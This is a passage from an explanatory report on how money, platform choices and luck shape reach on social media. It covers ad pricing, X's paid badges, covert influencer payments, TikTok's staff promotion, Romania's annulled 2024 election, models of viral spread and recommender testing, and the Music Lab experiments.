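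These prices also give a rough value for organic reach. The 13 billion views that the Democratic National Committee received in the 2026 election cycle would have cost about €43 million at the 2024 European price, or more than $150 million at the price of the neutral US test ads. The comparison is loose because a view is not the same as an ad impression, and the committee had to pay staff to make the posts. Even so, organic reach on that scale would be worth a lot to a campaign that could count on getting it.

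### Certainty, timing and a chosen audience

Much of what advertisers pay for is predictable reach, which campaigns usually cannot get from organic posts. An organic post may reach 200 people or 20 million. An advertiser who pays the going price can be fairly confident of getting a planned number of impressions, even for a message that few people would share.

An advertiser also controls when people see the message. A party can buy most of its ads for the week before a vote, or respond to a scandal the same afternoon. Capozzi found that spending and views rose significantly in the 30 days before Swiss referendums and fell immediately afterwards. An organic post may become popular on the wrong day, and X's feed drops ordinary posts after about two days.

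The third advantage is that advertisers can choose their audience. They can select people by age, location or interests, upload a list of known supporters, or ask for people who resemble those on the list. Some can also limit how often each person sees an ad, which spreads a budget over more people. Ali and colleagues used such a limit to make Facebook show their ads to people beyond those it favored. In the German election, 72% of political ads used some form of targeting beyond age, sex and location.

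Advertisers can apply these controls to organic posts as well. Hutchinson (2026), in *X offers Mention Boosts to Premium Business subscribers*, reports that X launched a feature in July 2026 that lets a brand pay to spread someone else's post about it, with a budget and duration the brand chooses. The brand can wait for customers to write something appealing and pay to promote only those posts.

Buying ads has its own restrictions. Platforms review ads before they run, and Facebook never approved a few that Ali and colleagues submitted. In some places, platforms don't sell political ads. Meta stopped selling them in the European Union in October 2025, so Hungary held its 2026 election under a ban (see "Elections in which advertising was banned or outspent").

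Even guaranteed impressions do not ensure results. In Capozzi's Swiss data, referendums with relatively more advertising on the Yes side passed more often, with a moderate correlation of 0.39. Advertising on the No side had no clear relationship with the outcome. Capozzi warns that the Yes-side correlation does not prove ads changed votes, because a popular proposal may attract both donors and voters.

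### Paid badges on X

X, formerly Twitter, sells a cheaper advantage that is not labeled as advertising. Its blue checkmark once meant that the company had confirmed the identity of a notable person or organization. Since November 2022, anyone has been able to get one by subscribing. The main Premium plan cost $8 a month in 2025.

The code that Twitter released in 2023 multiplied the ranking scores of these subscribers' posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. Among accounts a viewer did not follow, a subscriber's post could therefore outrank a non-subscriber's post that the viewer was almost twice as likely to engage with. A subscriber's post could also reach a stranger even if no one in the stranger's network had liked the post or followed its author.

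According to Bekavac and Mayer's audit of the September 2025 code, X had either deleted those multipliers or left them in code that the feed no longer uses. But the ranking model still receives an author's badge status as an input. It may have learned to raise or lower scores on that basis, and the code does not show which or by how much. The release also still contains a 2023 recommendation service that puts badge holders' posts first by default, and X's released software for phone notifications still uses it.

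X could settle the question by scoring the same posts twice, once with the badge and once without. Bekavac and Mayer propose that researchers request this test under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to some platform data. The answer would also matter legally, because the European consumer organization BEUC argues that X may have to label posts as advertising if a subscription has boosted them.

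Without such a test, most people rely on comparisons of subscribers and nonsubscribers. The largest, Buffer's *Does X Premium Really Boost Your Reach?* (2025), covers 18.8 million posts from 71,000 accounts between August 2024 and August 2025. About 27% of the accounts subscribed. Posts from regular accounts typically got fewer than 100 impressions, compared with about 600 for Premium accounts and more than 1,550 for accounts on the $40 Premium+ plan. Buffer estimates that subscribers get about ten times as much reach per post.

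The comparison does not show what would happen to an account that started paying. People who pay for X are more likely to run a business, post for a living or already have a large following, and all of these could raise reach without a boost from X. Those who choose the $40 plan probably differ even more from casual users. Buffer acknowledges that subscribers may have larger audiences and says that follower counts alone do not account for the gap, but it presents no comparison of accounts with equal numbers of followers.

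Accounts on the cheapest plan, which cost $3 and came without a checkmark, reached only slightly more people than regular accounts. That could mean the checkmark increases reach, or that serious users choose the plans that include it. A larger share of viewers also engaged with subscribers' posts, which could reflect better posts or better placement. Buffer sells tools for managing social media accounts and advertises them beside the results, so it has a commercial interest in convincing readers that reach can be improved.

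Studies that follow the same accounts over time avoid some of these problems. In *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?*, Barrie (2022) started with a public list of about 138,000 accounts that bought the badge in its first three days on sale, picked 961 with close links to far-right networks, and collected 4.8 million of their tweets. Retweets of their posts rose by 70% after Musk bought the company on 27 October 2022, but did not rise further once the accounts had badges.

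Barrie's data end within three weeks of the badge going on sale, when any effect of the badge was still hard to separate from the effects of the takeover. They also predate the first code release, so Twitter may not yet have introduced the multipliers. A 2025 study of visibility on Twitter also found no effect of the paid badge, as "Measurements of who gets seen" explains.

If the Premium subscription did cause the whole gap Buffer found, an account that posted 30 times a month would gain about 15,000 impressions for $8, a bargain at roughly 50 cents per thousand. But each post would still get only about 600 impressions, so a badge might help a small account get started but would not buy a mass audience.

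### Payments to the people who post

The most direct way to buy hidden reach is to pay someone who already has an audience. The viewer sees an ordinary post from a familiar person. US consumer rules require influencers to disclose when a company has paid them to endorse a product. Federal election rules do not require them to tell viewers about payments from a campaign, although the campaign must report its spending.

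Reach of this kind can be very expensive. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published videos by well-known American commentators. According to the indictment, the videos had received more than 16 million views on YouTube. That is over 60 cents a view, about fifty times what Ali and colleagues paid for each impression of their neutral ads. The comparison is rough because a video view usually involves more attention than an ad impression, and the videos also appeared on other platforms. The sponsors were also paying for secrecy and the commentators' credibility, which they could not have bought in an ad auction. The commentators said they had not known where the money came from.

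Another method is to pay many small accounts to repost short clips of one person or show. In August 2022, the *Observer* newspaper reported that members of a paid online program run by Andrew Tate, a former kickboxer known for misogynistic videos, could earn commission by recruiting new members. The program encouraged them to post Tate's most controversial clips. By then, videos tagged with Tate's name had received 11.6 billion views on TikTok. Someone who saw a few of these clips on unrelated accounts could easily have taken them for spontaneous enthusiasm.

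In clipping, a sponsor pays other people to make and post clips, which gives it many chances at organic success. Sponsors often pay according to views or sales, so when a clip fails, most of the loss falls on the people who posted it. The money gives people a reason to keep posting clips, but the recommender still determines which ones spread.

Sellers of fake engagement offer likes, comments, followers and views directly. Researchers at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia tested this market in 2019. For €300, they bought about 25,000 likes, 20,000 views, 5,000 followers and 3,500 comments on four large platforms. Four weeks later, about four in five of these purchases were still online.

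The purchases show that fake engagement was cheap and that platforms were slow to remove it, but not how many real people it helped posts reach. Bought views don't come from real people, and a recommender that learns from fake accounts may show the post to the wrong people. Bought engagement could still help a post look popular or get through an early trial, such as the one X gives to new posts.

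### Promotion by TikTok's staff

Platforms can also choose posts by hand and give them free reach. In January 2023, *Forbes* reported that TikTok employees could select individual videos and push them to a chosen number of views, a practice called "heating" inside the company. The report drew on internal documents and on six current and former employees. According to one document, heated videos accounted for about 1% to 2% of all daily views. TikTok had used heating to court influencers and brands, and did not label the videos.

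Some employees had misused this power to promote their own accounts or those of friends and partners. TikTok replied that it promoted some videos to diversify what people saw and introduce celebrities and new creators. It said only a few people could approve such promotion in the United States, and that promoted videos made up about 0.002% of videos in For You feeds.

The two percentages are compatible because one is a share of views and the other is a share of videos. Together, they would mean that the average heated video got 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video, although the figures may come from different periods and countries. *Forbes* did not report that people could buy heating. But a brand or celebrity that TikTok wanted as a partner could benefit from it, so its success would be weak evidence of how an unknown person's videos would do. Heating also complicates TikTok's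 2020 claim about follower counts, which described the software but not the choices staff made.

### Romania's annulled election of 2024

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom polls had long placed far behind the leaders, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. He had built much of his support on TikTok and declared zero campaign spending, so he appeared to have beaten established parties through engaging videos alone.

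Ten days later, President Klaus Iohannis released intelligence summaries that cast doubt on this account. They described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and payments to influencers who promoted Georgescu. According to figures the summaries attributed to TikTok, one user had given $381,000 within a month to accounts involved in the promotion. Investigators identified the user as Bogdan Peșchir, who worked in cryptocurrency and denied paying for a political campaign. TikTok bans paid political promotion, so viewers would have seen these videos as ordinary posts.

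On 6 December, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election. It had confirmed the first-round result four days earlier, and Romanians abroad had begun voting in the runoff. The court held that Georgescu's declared budget of zero did not fit the evidence of a large campaign. It also found that he had gained an unfair advantage through hidden uses of digital technology and AI. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, responded in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone, and that the effect of an online campaign on voters is hard to prove.

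Later reports made the source of the money less clear. In December 2024, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax officials had traced one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition. The party had hired an agency, and more than a hundred influencers described the qualities of an ideal president without naming anyone. Many comments under their videos named Georgescu. The party said it had not meant to promote him and asked for an investigation.

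Romanian authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 repeat election. Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won it. In September 2025, prosecutors charged Georgescu with offenses that included involvement in a plot against the constitutional order, and described the online campaign as part of a Russian operation. Georgescu denies wrongdoing. TikTok has disputed part of the original intelligence. It told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts tied to Georgescu's campaign, according to documents the US House Judiciary Committee published in February 2026. But TikTok had reported removing smaller networks of fake accounts that supported Georgescu and other candidates.

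At the prices parties paid Meta in 2024, $381,000 would have bought about 110 million ad impressions, or six for every registered voter in Romania, so the reported payments were large enough to matter. But the published evidence does not show how many of Georgescu's views came from the payments and how many his videos would have drawn anyway, so the case is poor evidence that unfunded content can win a mass audience. It is also poor evidence that money was enough, because the National Liberals paid for influencers as well as ordinary advertising, and their candidate, Nicolae Ciucă, finished fifth with less than 9% of the vote.

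## Mathematical models of quality, promotion and spread

Mathematical models of how messages spread help explain why paid and unpaid success are so hard to separate in cases like Georgescu's. A viewer reached through paid promotion may share a post or help the recommender learn who likes it, and so bring in others whom nobody paid to reach.

### Seed audiences and sharing

Watts and Peretti (2007), in *Viral Marketing for the Real World*, set out the simplest model. It starts with a seed audience, the people who see a message first. If the seed audience has N people and each viewer brings in R new viewers on average, the first round of sharing adds N × R people, the second adds N × R², and so on. As long as R is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before, and the total is:

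N + NR + NR² + NR³ + … = N / (1 − R)

Suppose the seed audience has 10,000 people. If R is 0.5, they bring in 5,000 more, who bring in 2,500, and the message eventually reaches 20,000 people in total. If R is 0.9, it reaches 100,000.

When R, the average number of new people each viewer brings in, is above 1, each round of sharing is larger than the last, and growth stops only when the message runs out of new people who would pass it on. The size of the seed audience then matters much less. If R is 2, starting with a hundred times as many people saves only about seven rounds. But a message with a small seed audience can still die out by chance. If the number of people each viewer brings in follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.1, a message that starts with one viewer dies out 82% of the time. With ten initial viewers, it dies out 14% of the time, and with a hundred, close to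 0%.

When R is below 1, the effects of money and engagement on reach multiply. A budget can increase N, the seed audience, while R depends on how people respond. Doubling N doubles the total audience, and so does raising R from 0.5 to 0.75. At an R of 0.9, each paid viewer leads to nine unpaid ones, so the same budget reaches many more people if they want to share the message. To reach 100,000 people, a company would need a seed audience of 50,000 at an R of 0.5 but only 10,000 at 0.9. Liu-Thompkins likewise concludes in *Seeding Viral Content* that the need for a large seed audience falls as message quality rises.

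*Viral Marketing for the Real World* (Watts, Peretti and Frumin, 2016), a longer version of the article, gives figures for several campaigns from the mid-2000s. Three used software that encouraged people to forward a message. Another seven were ads that the advertising agency JWT ran on the Huffington Post, a news site that Peretti had helped found. The table shows the three forwarding campaigns and the best and worst of the seven ads.

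| Campaign | Seed audience | Extra audience | Total ÷ seed | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tide Coldwater detergent | 960,954 | 40,679 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| Petition for gun control | 22,582 | 31,590 | 2.4 | 0.58 |
| Hurricane Katrina appeal | 7,064 | 23,544 | 4.3 | 0.77 |
| Weakest JWT ad (views) | 6,973 | 7,190 | 2.0 | 0.51 |
| Strongest JWT ad (views) | 4,073 | 140,088 | 35 | 0.97 |

No campaign reached an R of 1. The strongest of the seven JWT ads still earned 74% of their combined extra views, although the same agency made all seven and ran them on the same site in the same week. Small differences in R have large effects when R is close to 1, which is one reason a few messages get a large share of attention.

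These figures illustrate the formula but do not test it, because the values of R come from the totals. Counts for each round show that R was not constant. In the Tide campaign, each person in the seed audience brought in about 0.04 others, while each of those recruits brought in about 0.14, possibly because a message from a friend was more persuasive than one from the company. Some of the extra views of the JWT ads came from free publicity.

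R is probably much lower for most messages. Messy Matters' *This Post Won't Go Viral* reports that in six domains only 1% to 6% of adoptions occurred more than one step from a seed. This share equals R² in the formula, so R would be about 0.10 to 0.25. Sharing would then increase the seed audience by only about a tenth to a third. "Measurements of who gets seen" covers the size of such cascades.

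### Test audiences

A recommender can spread a post that no viewer shares, because it can show the post to more people itself. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) describes platforms as quickly testing posts on random samples of viewers, of various sizes, and judging the posts by the response.

A simple version of this process shows how luck and money affect reach. Suppose a recommender shows a post to 200 people, then to 2,000, then to 20,000 and so on, and stops when fewer than 6% of a group like it. Of all possible viewers, 7% would like the stronger of two posts and 5% would like the weaker one. X's trial for new posts also ends at 200 views, but the other numbers are illustrative.

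| Test | Stronger post passes | Weaker post passes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 viewers | 75% | 30% |
| 2,000 viewers | 97% | 2.5% |
| Both tests | 72% | 0.8% |

After the first test, the groups are so large that the stronger post almost always passes and the weaker one almost never does. Nearly all the luck is in that test, where a quarter of the stronger posts fail. In terms of the seed model, a post that passes gets ten new viewers for each viewer in the previous group, and a post that fails gets none. A recommender can therefore produce enormous growth without any sharing, and can also end it abruptly.

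The author could replace the first test by buying the post's first 2,000 impressions, which would cost about $25 at the price Ali and colleagues paid for neutral ads in 2019. If the recommender treats paid viewers' reactions like anyone else's, the stronger post's chance of getting through rises from 72% to 97%. The weaker post's chance rises only to 2.5%, because buying impressions doesn't improve viewers' response to it. Its author could keep buying larger audiences, at $250 for 20,000 impressions and $2,500 for 200,000, but the post would stop spreading when the payments stopped.

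Paying for viewers also helps only if they are likely enough to like the post. If only 5.5% of them would like the stronger post, it passes the 2,000-viewer test just 18% of the time, so the author would do better not to pay.

In *Guiding the Recommender*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found signs of this problem on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app that employs two of them. They compared 2,560 posts whose creators had bought one small promotion with 2,560 that had never been promoted. Among posts with a low click rate before the promotion, promoted ones later drew over 200% more engagement than unpromoted ones. Among posts that started with a high click rate, promoted ones got about 25% fewer impressions and clicks.

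Liu and colleagues think the paid campaigns showed strong posts to poorly matched viewers, whose weak response lowered the recommender's estimate of the posts' appeal. This explanation fits the model, but the study was observational. Creators chose which posts to promote, and some may have paid because a post that had started well was already fading. The study still suggests that promotion can help weak posts most, which would narrow the advantage of good content.

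Early errors in estimating a post's appeal can also be permanent. Liu and colleagues note that a recommender may stop showing a post once its estimated appeal falls below a cutoff. The recommender then collects no more data that could correct the estimate.

### When the better item wins

Other models examine what happens when past popularity affects which items people see. Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues (2018), in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, describe a market in which people see a ranked list of items, try one and decide whether to buy it. Item i has an appeal, Aᵢ, which is how much people want to try it beforehand, and a quality, qᵢ, which is the chance that someone who tries it will buy it. Its place in the list has a visibility, vᵢ. After dᵢ people have bought the item, the chance that the next person tries it is:

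vᵢ(Aᵢ + dᵢ) / Σ vⱼ(Aⱼ + dⱼ)

Each purchase therefore makes further trials of the same item more likely. Van Hentenryck and colleagues prove that if the platform always ranks items by quality, the best item's share of purchases approaches 100% in the long run. This happens even if the item has little initial appeal, because people who try it are more likely to buy it and it has the most visible place. Social influence causes the growth in its share. If past purchases did not affect what people try, each item's share of purchases would stay roughly constant.

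If two items are equally good and equally visible, chance determines their market shares. The market then behaves like an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same color. The share of red balls eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. In a fifth of cases, one color ends up with more than 90% of the balls.

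Ranking by past purchases can give an early favorite the most visible place before people have had a fair chance to try its rivals. The Music Lab, described in "Controlled experiments on quality, early popularity and luck", tested this on real listeners.

The proof assumes that the platform already knows each item's quality. In *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (2018), Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues simulated a platform that has to learn it. Their software estimated the quality of 50 songs from the share of listeners who downloaded each one, starting with a sample of ten listeners per song. It then chose the order that would produce the most downloads from the next listener. This ranking produced more downloads than ranking songs by download count, and it often found hits that the other ranking missed. Its advantage was larger when the best songs had the least appealing names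 and bands.

The main practical lesson is to divide responses by impressions. A post with 1,000 likes from 50,000 impressions has more likes than one with 60 from 1,000, but viewers like the second post three times as often. X's ranking score uses predicted probabilities rather than totals, so it resembles ranking by quality in this respect. But these models define quality as the chance that someone who tries an item will buy or download it, which is a form of engagement, so a misleading video would do as well as a truthful one that viewers liked equally.

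Popularity does not always hide quality, however. Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, assume that each user inspects K items and picks the best of them. The chance of inspecting an item depends on its popularity rank, r:

chance ∝ r^(−α)

When α is 0, popularity has no effect, and each user needs to compare only two items for popularity to eventually match quality. But users see many poor items and often choose one. When α is between 0 and 1, users may need to compare a very large number of items before the best ones rise. When α is above 1, a small number is enough again, although the best item takes most of the market. A strong popularity bias probably helps because many users see the leading items together and can pick the better one.

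This result depends on users who judge for themselves. As the share of users who choose the most popular item grows, the ranking gets worse, and beyond some point the other users cannot correct it. The result also describes the long run with a fixed set of items. X drops ordinary posts after about two days, so a good post may disappear before users have corrected its ranking.

*Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues, 2026) simulated networks in which new posts keep arriving, and compared a chronological feed with one that ranked posts by total engagement. Each post had an informativeness score from −1 to +1. On a network like Twitter's, where people follow one another, ranking by engagement raised the average score of the posts people saw from 0.42 to 0.48.

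On a network like TikTok's, where any post can reach anyone, it lowered the average from 0.38 to 0.03. A few of the earliest posts collected engagement and stayed at the top, so only 0.2% of posts got any viewers, compared with 17% in the chronological feed. Across ten runs, the average score ranged from −0.24 to +0.44 depending on which posts happened to come first, so the winning posts were not consistently bad.

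A feed that recommends strangers' posts therefore gives unknown authors a chance at a huge audience, but that audience may go to whoever posted early or got lucky. The simulated feed was cruder than TikTok's because it gave every user the same ranking and never ranked posts lower as they aged. Personalized predictions and limits on a post's age should reduce this lock-in.

### Creators competing for the recommender's favor

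The models so far treat posts as fixed, but people also change what they make to suit the recommender. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, describe this as an exposure game, in which each creator chooses the content that will win the most exposure given what rivals are making. The game is in equilibrium when no creator could gain exposure by changing only their own content.

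Hron and colleagues' game covers recommenders that match a list of numbers for each viewer with one for each post, as X does when it looks for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Creators in effect choose their posts' numbers, and quality helps a post win reach only as far as it improves the match. The researchers prove that seemingly harmless design choices affect what creators have reason to produce. They also find that the diversity of content depends strongly on exploration, which is how often a recommender shows something other than its best guess. They suggest that platforms run such models before launching a recommender to see which content it would encourage.

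Fan Yao, a computer scientist, has worked with researchers at Meta on a related model. Yao lists work by Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt alongside that of Hron and colleagues as another exposure game, and adds a version in which creators choose how much to produce. The platform divides views by a common formula called softmax, in which s is a post's relevance score and τ (tau) is the amount of exploration:

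share of views = e^(sᵢ/τ) / Σ e^(sⱼ/τ)

Suppose one post scores 1.0, its rival scores 0.8 and τ is 0.1. The better post gets 88% of the views. But if the rival's author publishes 99 posts that each score 0.8, the better post's share falls to 7%. With τ at 0.02, it would keep over 99% of the views even against those 99 posts. More exploration gives newcomers a chance but also rewards mass production, so platforms that explore need to limit how much one author gains from posting repeatedly. X, for example, reduces the scores of authors who appear more than once in a feed.

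In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier model creators who can invest in quality and clickbait. The platform recommends the post that scores highest on its chosen measure, as long as the post gives users a minimum benefit.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that engagement equals quality plus clickbait, while the user's benefit equals quality minus clickbait and must not fall below zero. A unit of quality costs the creator $1, and a unit of clickbait costs 20 cents. A post with 6 units of quality and no clickbait costs $6, scores 6 for engagement and gives the user a benefit of 6. A post with 4 units of each costs $4.80 and scores 8, so it wins, although it gives the user no benefit.

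Quality still matters in this example, because a post with no quality could not contain any clickbait. The most successful posts may therefore be better made than most others but still bad for their viewers. Recommending acceptable posts at random would remove the reward for both clickbait and quality. A better remedy is to measure something that clickbait lowers, which is the purpose of YouTube's viewer surveys and of X's penalty for choosing "not interested".

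### Why a platform might limit organic reach

Marketers such as Bradford claim that platforms hold back organic posts to sell ads. Economists have studied a similar conflict at search engines. According to *Search engines* (White, 2013), good unpaid results attract users but can take revenue from the paid links beside them.

Chen and colleagues model a social media platform that earns money only from ads. Viewers spend time on every post and ad, and they leave if the feed as a whole is not worth that time. Suppose each item takes 2 cents' worth of a viewer's time, and the viewer gets 3 cents' worth of enjoyment from each of 30 posts. The posts leave a surplus of 30 cents, so the platform can add 15 ads before the viewer would rather leave.

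In this example, hiding five of the posts would reduce the number of ads the viewer tolerates to 12 or 13, so the platform would lose money by suppressing content that people like. But an organic post that the viewer does not enjoy at all uses up as much patience as an ad and earns nothing, and many company posts may be like this. Their organic reach could collapse because the platform is replacing dull unpaid posts with ads, even if it never singles out companies as potential customers.

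The model also shows why a platform might recommend some posts at a loss. Exposure encourages creators to work harder, which improves what their existing viewers see. The platform therefore sometimes shows a talented creator's posts to people who don't care for the subject. Creators below a certain level of ability get no exposure, while those just above it get a substantial amount. Chen and colleagues call this gap an attention cliff. It arises because a creator with few viewers has little reason to work hard, and poor work attracts few viewers.

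Platforms do not know exactly how much each viewer values good content, so they cannot turn all of that value into ad revenue. Chen and colleagues show that this makes platforms more selective about whom they promote than they would be with full information. The effect is worst for niche subjects, which may disappear.

In Chen and colleagues' model, higher ad revenue leads platforms to reward talented creators with money instead of showing their posts to uninterested viewers, which makes recommendations more relevant. In *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026), by contrast, a platform that carries more ads, or earns more from each one, has less incentive to invest in the quality of its content.

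Ren's (2025) *Navigating the Creator Economy* comes closer than either of these models to addressing the marketers' complaint that a platform withholds reach from the same people to whom it sells promotion. In Ren's model, a platform divides a limited number of views between good content and content whose creators pay for promotion. Giving more weight to promotion does not always make creators spend more, and it can raise or lower the quality of their content. Selling promotion makes sense for the platform only if content is cheap enough to produce and the number of creators is moderate.

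Ren also finds that competition between platforms can shift views towards paying creators and lower content quality compared with a monopoly. More rivals for Meta would therefore not necessarily end the shortage of organic reach. Wang, Feng and Wan (2026), in *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platform*, conclude that a platform that maximizes revenue should cap successful newcomers' followings at a certain size, because further investment in them is no longer profitable.

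These models show that limiting organic reach can be profitable under some conditions, but not that any platform does it to sell ads. To find out, researchers would need to know whether a platform gives less organic reach to accounts that seem likely to buy promotion than to other accounts whose posts get an equally good response from viewers.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

Someone who cannot predict which post will succeed can publish many. If each post independently has a 0.1% chance of becoming a hit, 1,000 posts give a 63% chance of at least one hit, with a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. Raising the chance of at least one hit to 99% takes about 4,600 posts.

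Whether this is a good strategy depends on the cost of each attempt. Watts and colleagues warned companies that they might have to run dozens or even hundreds of viral campaigns before one succeeded, which is expensive if each needs its own website or film. A million ad impressions would cost about $12,000 at the price of the neutral US test ads. If one post in a thousand is a hit and brings a million views, publishing is therefore cheaper than advertising only if each post costs less than about $12 to make. AI can lower that cost (see "AI-made content and AI-run accounts").

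But one actor's posts are not independent. Suppose that 10% of accounts have a 1% chance of a hit with each post, while the other 90% have no chance because their content or audience is wrong. The average chance is still 0.1% per post. Yet an account chosen at random has only a 10% chance of getting a hit from 1,000 posts, rather than the 63% it would have if posts were independent, because nearly all the hits go to the 10% of accounts that can succeed. After several hundred failures, the actor should suspect that the account has no chance and change its approach.

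Posts from one actor share a style, a set of followers and often a subject, so the same weakness can make them all fail. If a platform labels an account as spam, all its posts may lose their chance of reaching strangers. Posts published together also compete for the same viewers. Successes are also linked, because one hit can bring followers who give later posts a better start. Using several accounts would spread some of these risks, but not the risk that the actor makes posts nobody likes.

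The odds also depend on the platform. *Shorter Is Different* (2024) found that on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, views varied more among videos by the same creator than on a traditional long-video platform. Ordinary creators therefore had a relatively better chance of an occasional hit, even though the top videos took a larger share of all views.

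## Controlled experiments on quality, early popularity and luck

It is impossible to tell from a single hit whether its success was likely or lucky, because nobody can rerun history to see how often the same item would win. Researchers address this by letting several separate audiences choose among the same items, or by giving randomly chosen items a head start. Others have compared whole feeds to see which posts a recommender selects when it ranks by engagement.

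### The Music Lab

Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran an online music market called the Music Lab between October 2004 and March 2005 (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). Its 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a website for American teenagers, could play any of 48 songs, rate each one from one to five stars and download it for free. Half played no more than one song.

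The songs had to be unfamiliar, so the team sampled about 200 bands from a site where musicians posted their work and dropped those that already had an audience. Of the rest, 51 agreed to take part, and the team used the 48 that fit on the screen. Two experts in popular music recognized none of them. Participants' reports of which bands they knew were less reliable, since about 15% said they had at least heard of a band that the researchers had made up.

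The software randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. One group of about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight groups, of about 700 people each, also saw how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, so these eight groups amounted to eight runs of the same contest.

The team ran the study twice, with different participants. In Experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person. In Experiment 2, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top for people who could see the download counts.

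A song's quality was its share of downloads in the group that saw no counts:

quality = downloads of the song / downloads of all songs

This is what the audience liked when each person chose alone, which is closer to engagement than to merit. Salganik and Watts later called it "appeal" instead, in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (2009).

The table compares the two experiments. The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when all songs get the same number of downloads and close to 1 when one song gets every download. The winning songs' shares come from *Predictability in an 'Unpredictable' Artificial Cultural Market* (Ormerod and Glass, 2009), which reanalyzed the data. If all 48 songs had done equally well, each would have had a share of 2.1%.

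| | Experiment 1: random order | Experiment 2: sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of playing the current top song, counts visible | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of playing a mid-ranked song, counts visible | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient, no counts | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, counts visible | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Winner's share of downloads, no counts | 4.9% | 3.6% |
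| Winner's share, counts visible (average of eight groups) | 7.8% | 15.1% |

Seeing what others had downloaded made the most popular songs more popular, and sorting the list increased their popularity further. Sorting also made it harder to predict which songs would win. A song's share differed between groups by about 50% more in Experiment 2 than in Experiment 1, although a gap of that size could just about be due to chance.

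### How far quality predicted success

Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a 2007 article for the *New York Times Magazine*, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th of 48 in quality but came first in one group and 40th in another. A song among the five best in quality had only a 50% chance of finishing in a group's top five.

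Salganik and Watts also calculated how much better an executive could predict songs' shares by knowing every song's appeal in advance. They measured error by adding up the gaps between predicted and actual shares for all 48 songs. In Experiment 2, predicting an equal share for every song gave a total error of 0.77. Using each song's appeal as the prediction reduced the error to 0.65, an improvement of only 16%.

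That figure understates the effect of quality. Sorted lists magnified the lead of good songs, so a prediction could put the right song first and still score badly because it underestimated the lead. The effect of quality was also clear in averages. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight groups, the results of Experiments 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.93. A label with dozens of good songs could therefore expect to do well overall, although a band releasing only one depended heavily on luck.

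Much of the luck came at the start. In half of the 18 groups that Ormerod and Glass examined, the eventual winner was already leading, alone or tied with at most three others, after ten downloads or fewer. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (Colbaugh, Glass and Ormerod, 2009) covers the top five songs in each group that had a sorted list. Appeal explained less than half of the variation in those songs' final shares, while their shares after 15% of the activity explained about 80%. But early leads also reflect quality, and comparing only winners leaves out the songs that had already lost because they were bad.

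Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) found in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* that popularity affected which songs people played, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. If so, good songs failed mostly because few people played them, and those who did judged them much as they would have anyway.

A third experiment fits this explanation. Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 people, who were mostly older and more international than the teenagers and played twice as many songs each. Appeal reduced the prediction error by 38%, more than double the earlier figure. Salganik and Watts suspect that good songs were less likely to go unnoticed because people sampled so many. The comparison is rough, however, because only two groups saw counts.

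The new audience also had different tastes. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight teenage groups in Experiment 2, but came fifth and sixth in the two older groups. A song's success with one audience was almost useless for predicting its success with the other, reducing the error by 2% in one direction and increasing it by 3% in the other.

### Turning the chart upside down

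In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts ran an experiment with 12,207 participants to test whether false popularity lasts. They let real download counts build up, then swapped them between songs so that the most popular song appeared least popular, the second most popular appeared second least popular, and so on. Later participants saw these false counts, updated with new downloads. A comparison group saw the true counts.

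Most songs with inflated counts went on to get more downloads than they would otherwise have had, and most with deflated counts got fewer. But the very best songs recovered over time, so the ranking did not settle into the inverted order. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, probably because the songs at the top of the list were now worse.

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt has since argued in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that such recoveries are normal because, even when many people follow the crowd, others pick what they think is best, and their choices give later people a reason to do the same. In van de Rijt's own experiment, which had enough participants for each trial to settle, the better option eventually took the lead every time. This favors quality in a market that stays open for years, but a post on X has only about two days.

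For advertisers, both results suggest that promotion can keep a mediocre item ahead of slightly better ones for a while, but is much less likely to keep it ahead of an outstanding one.

### Giving random items a first push

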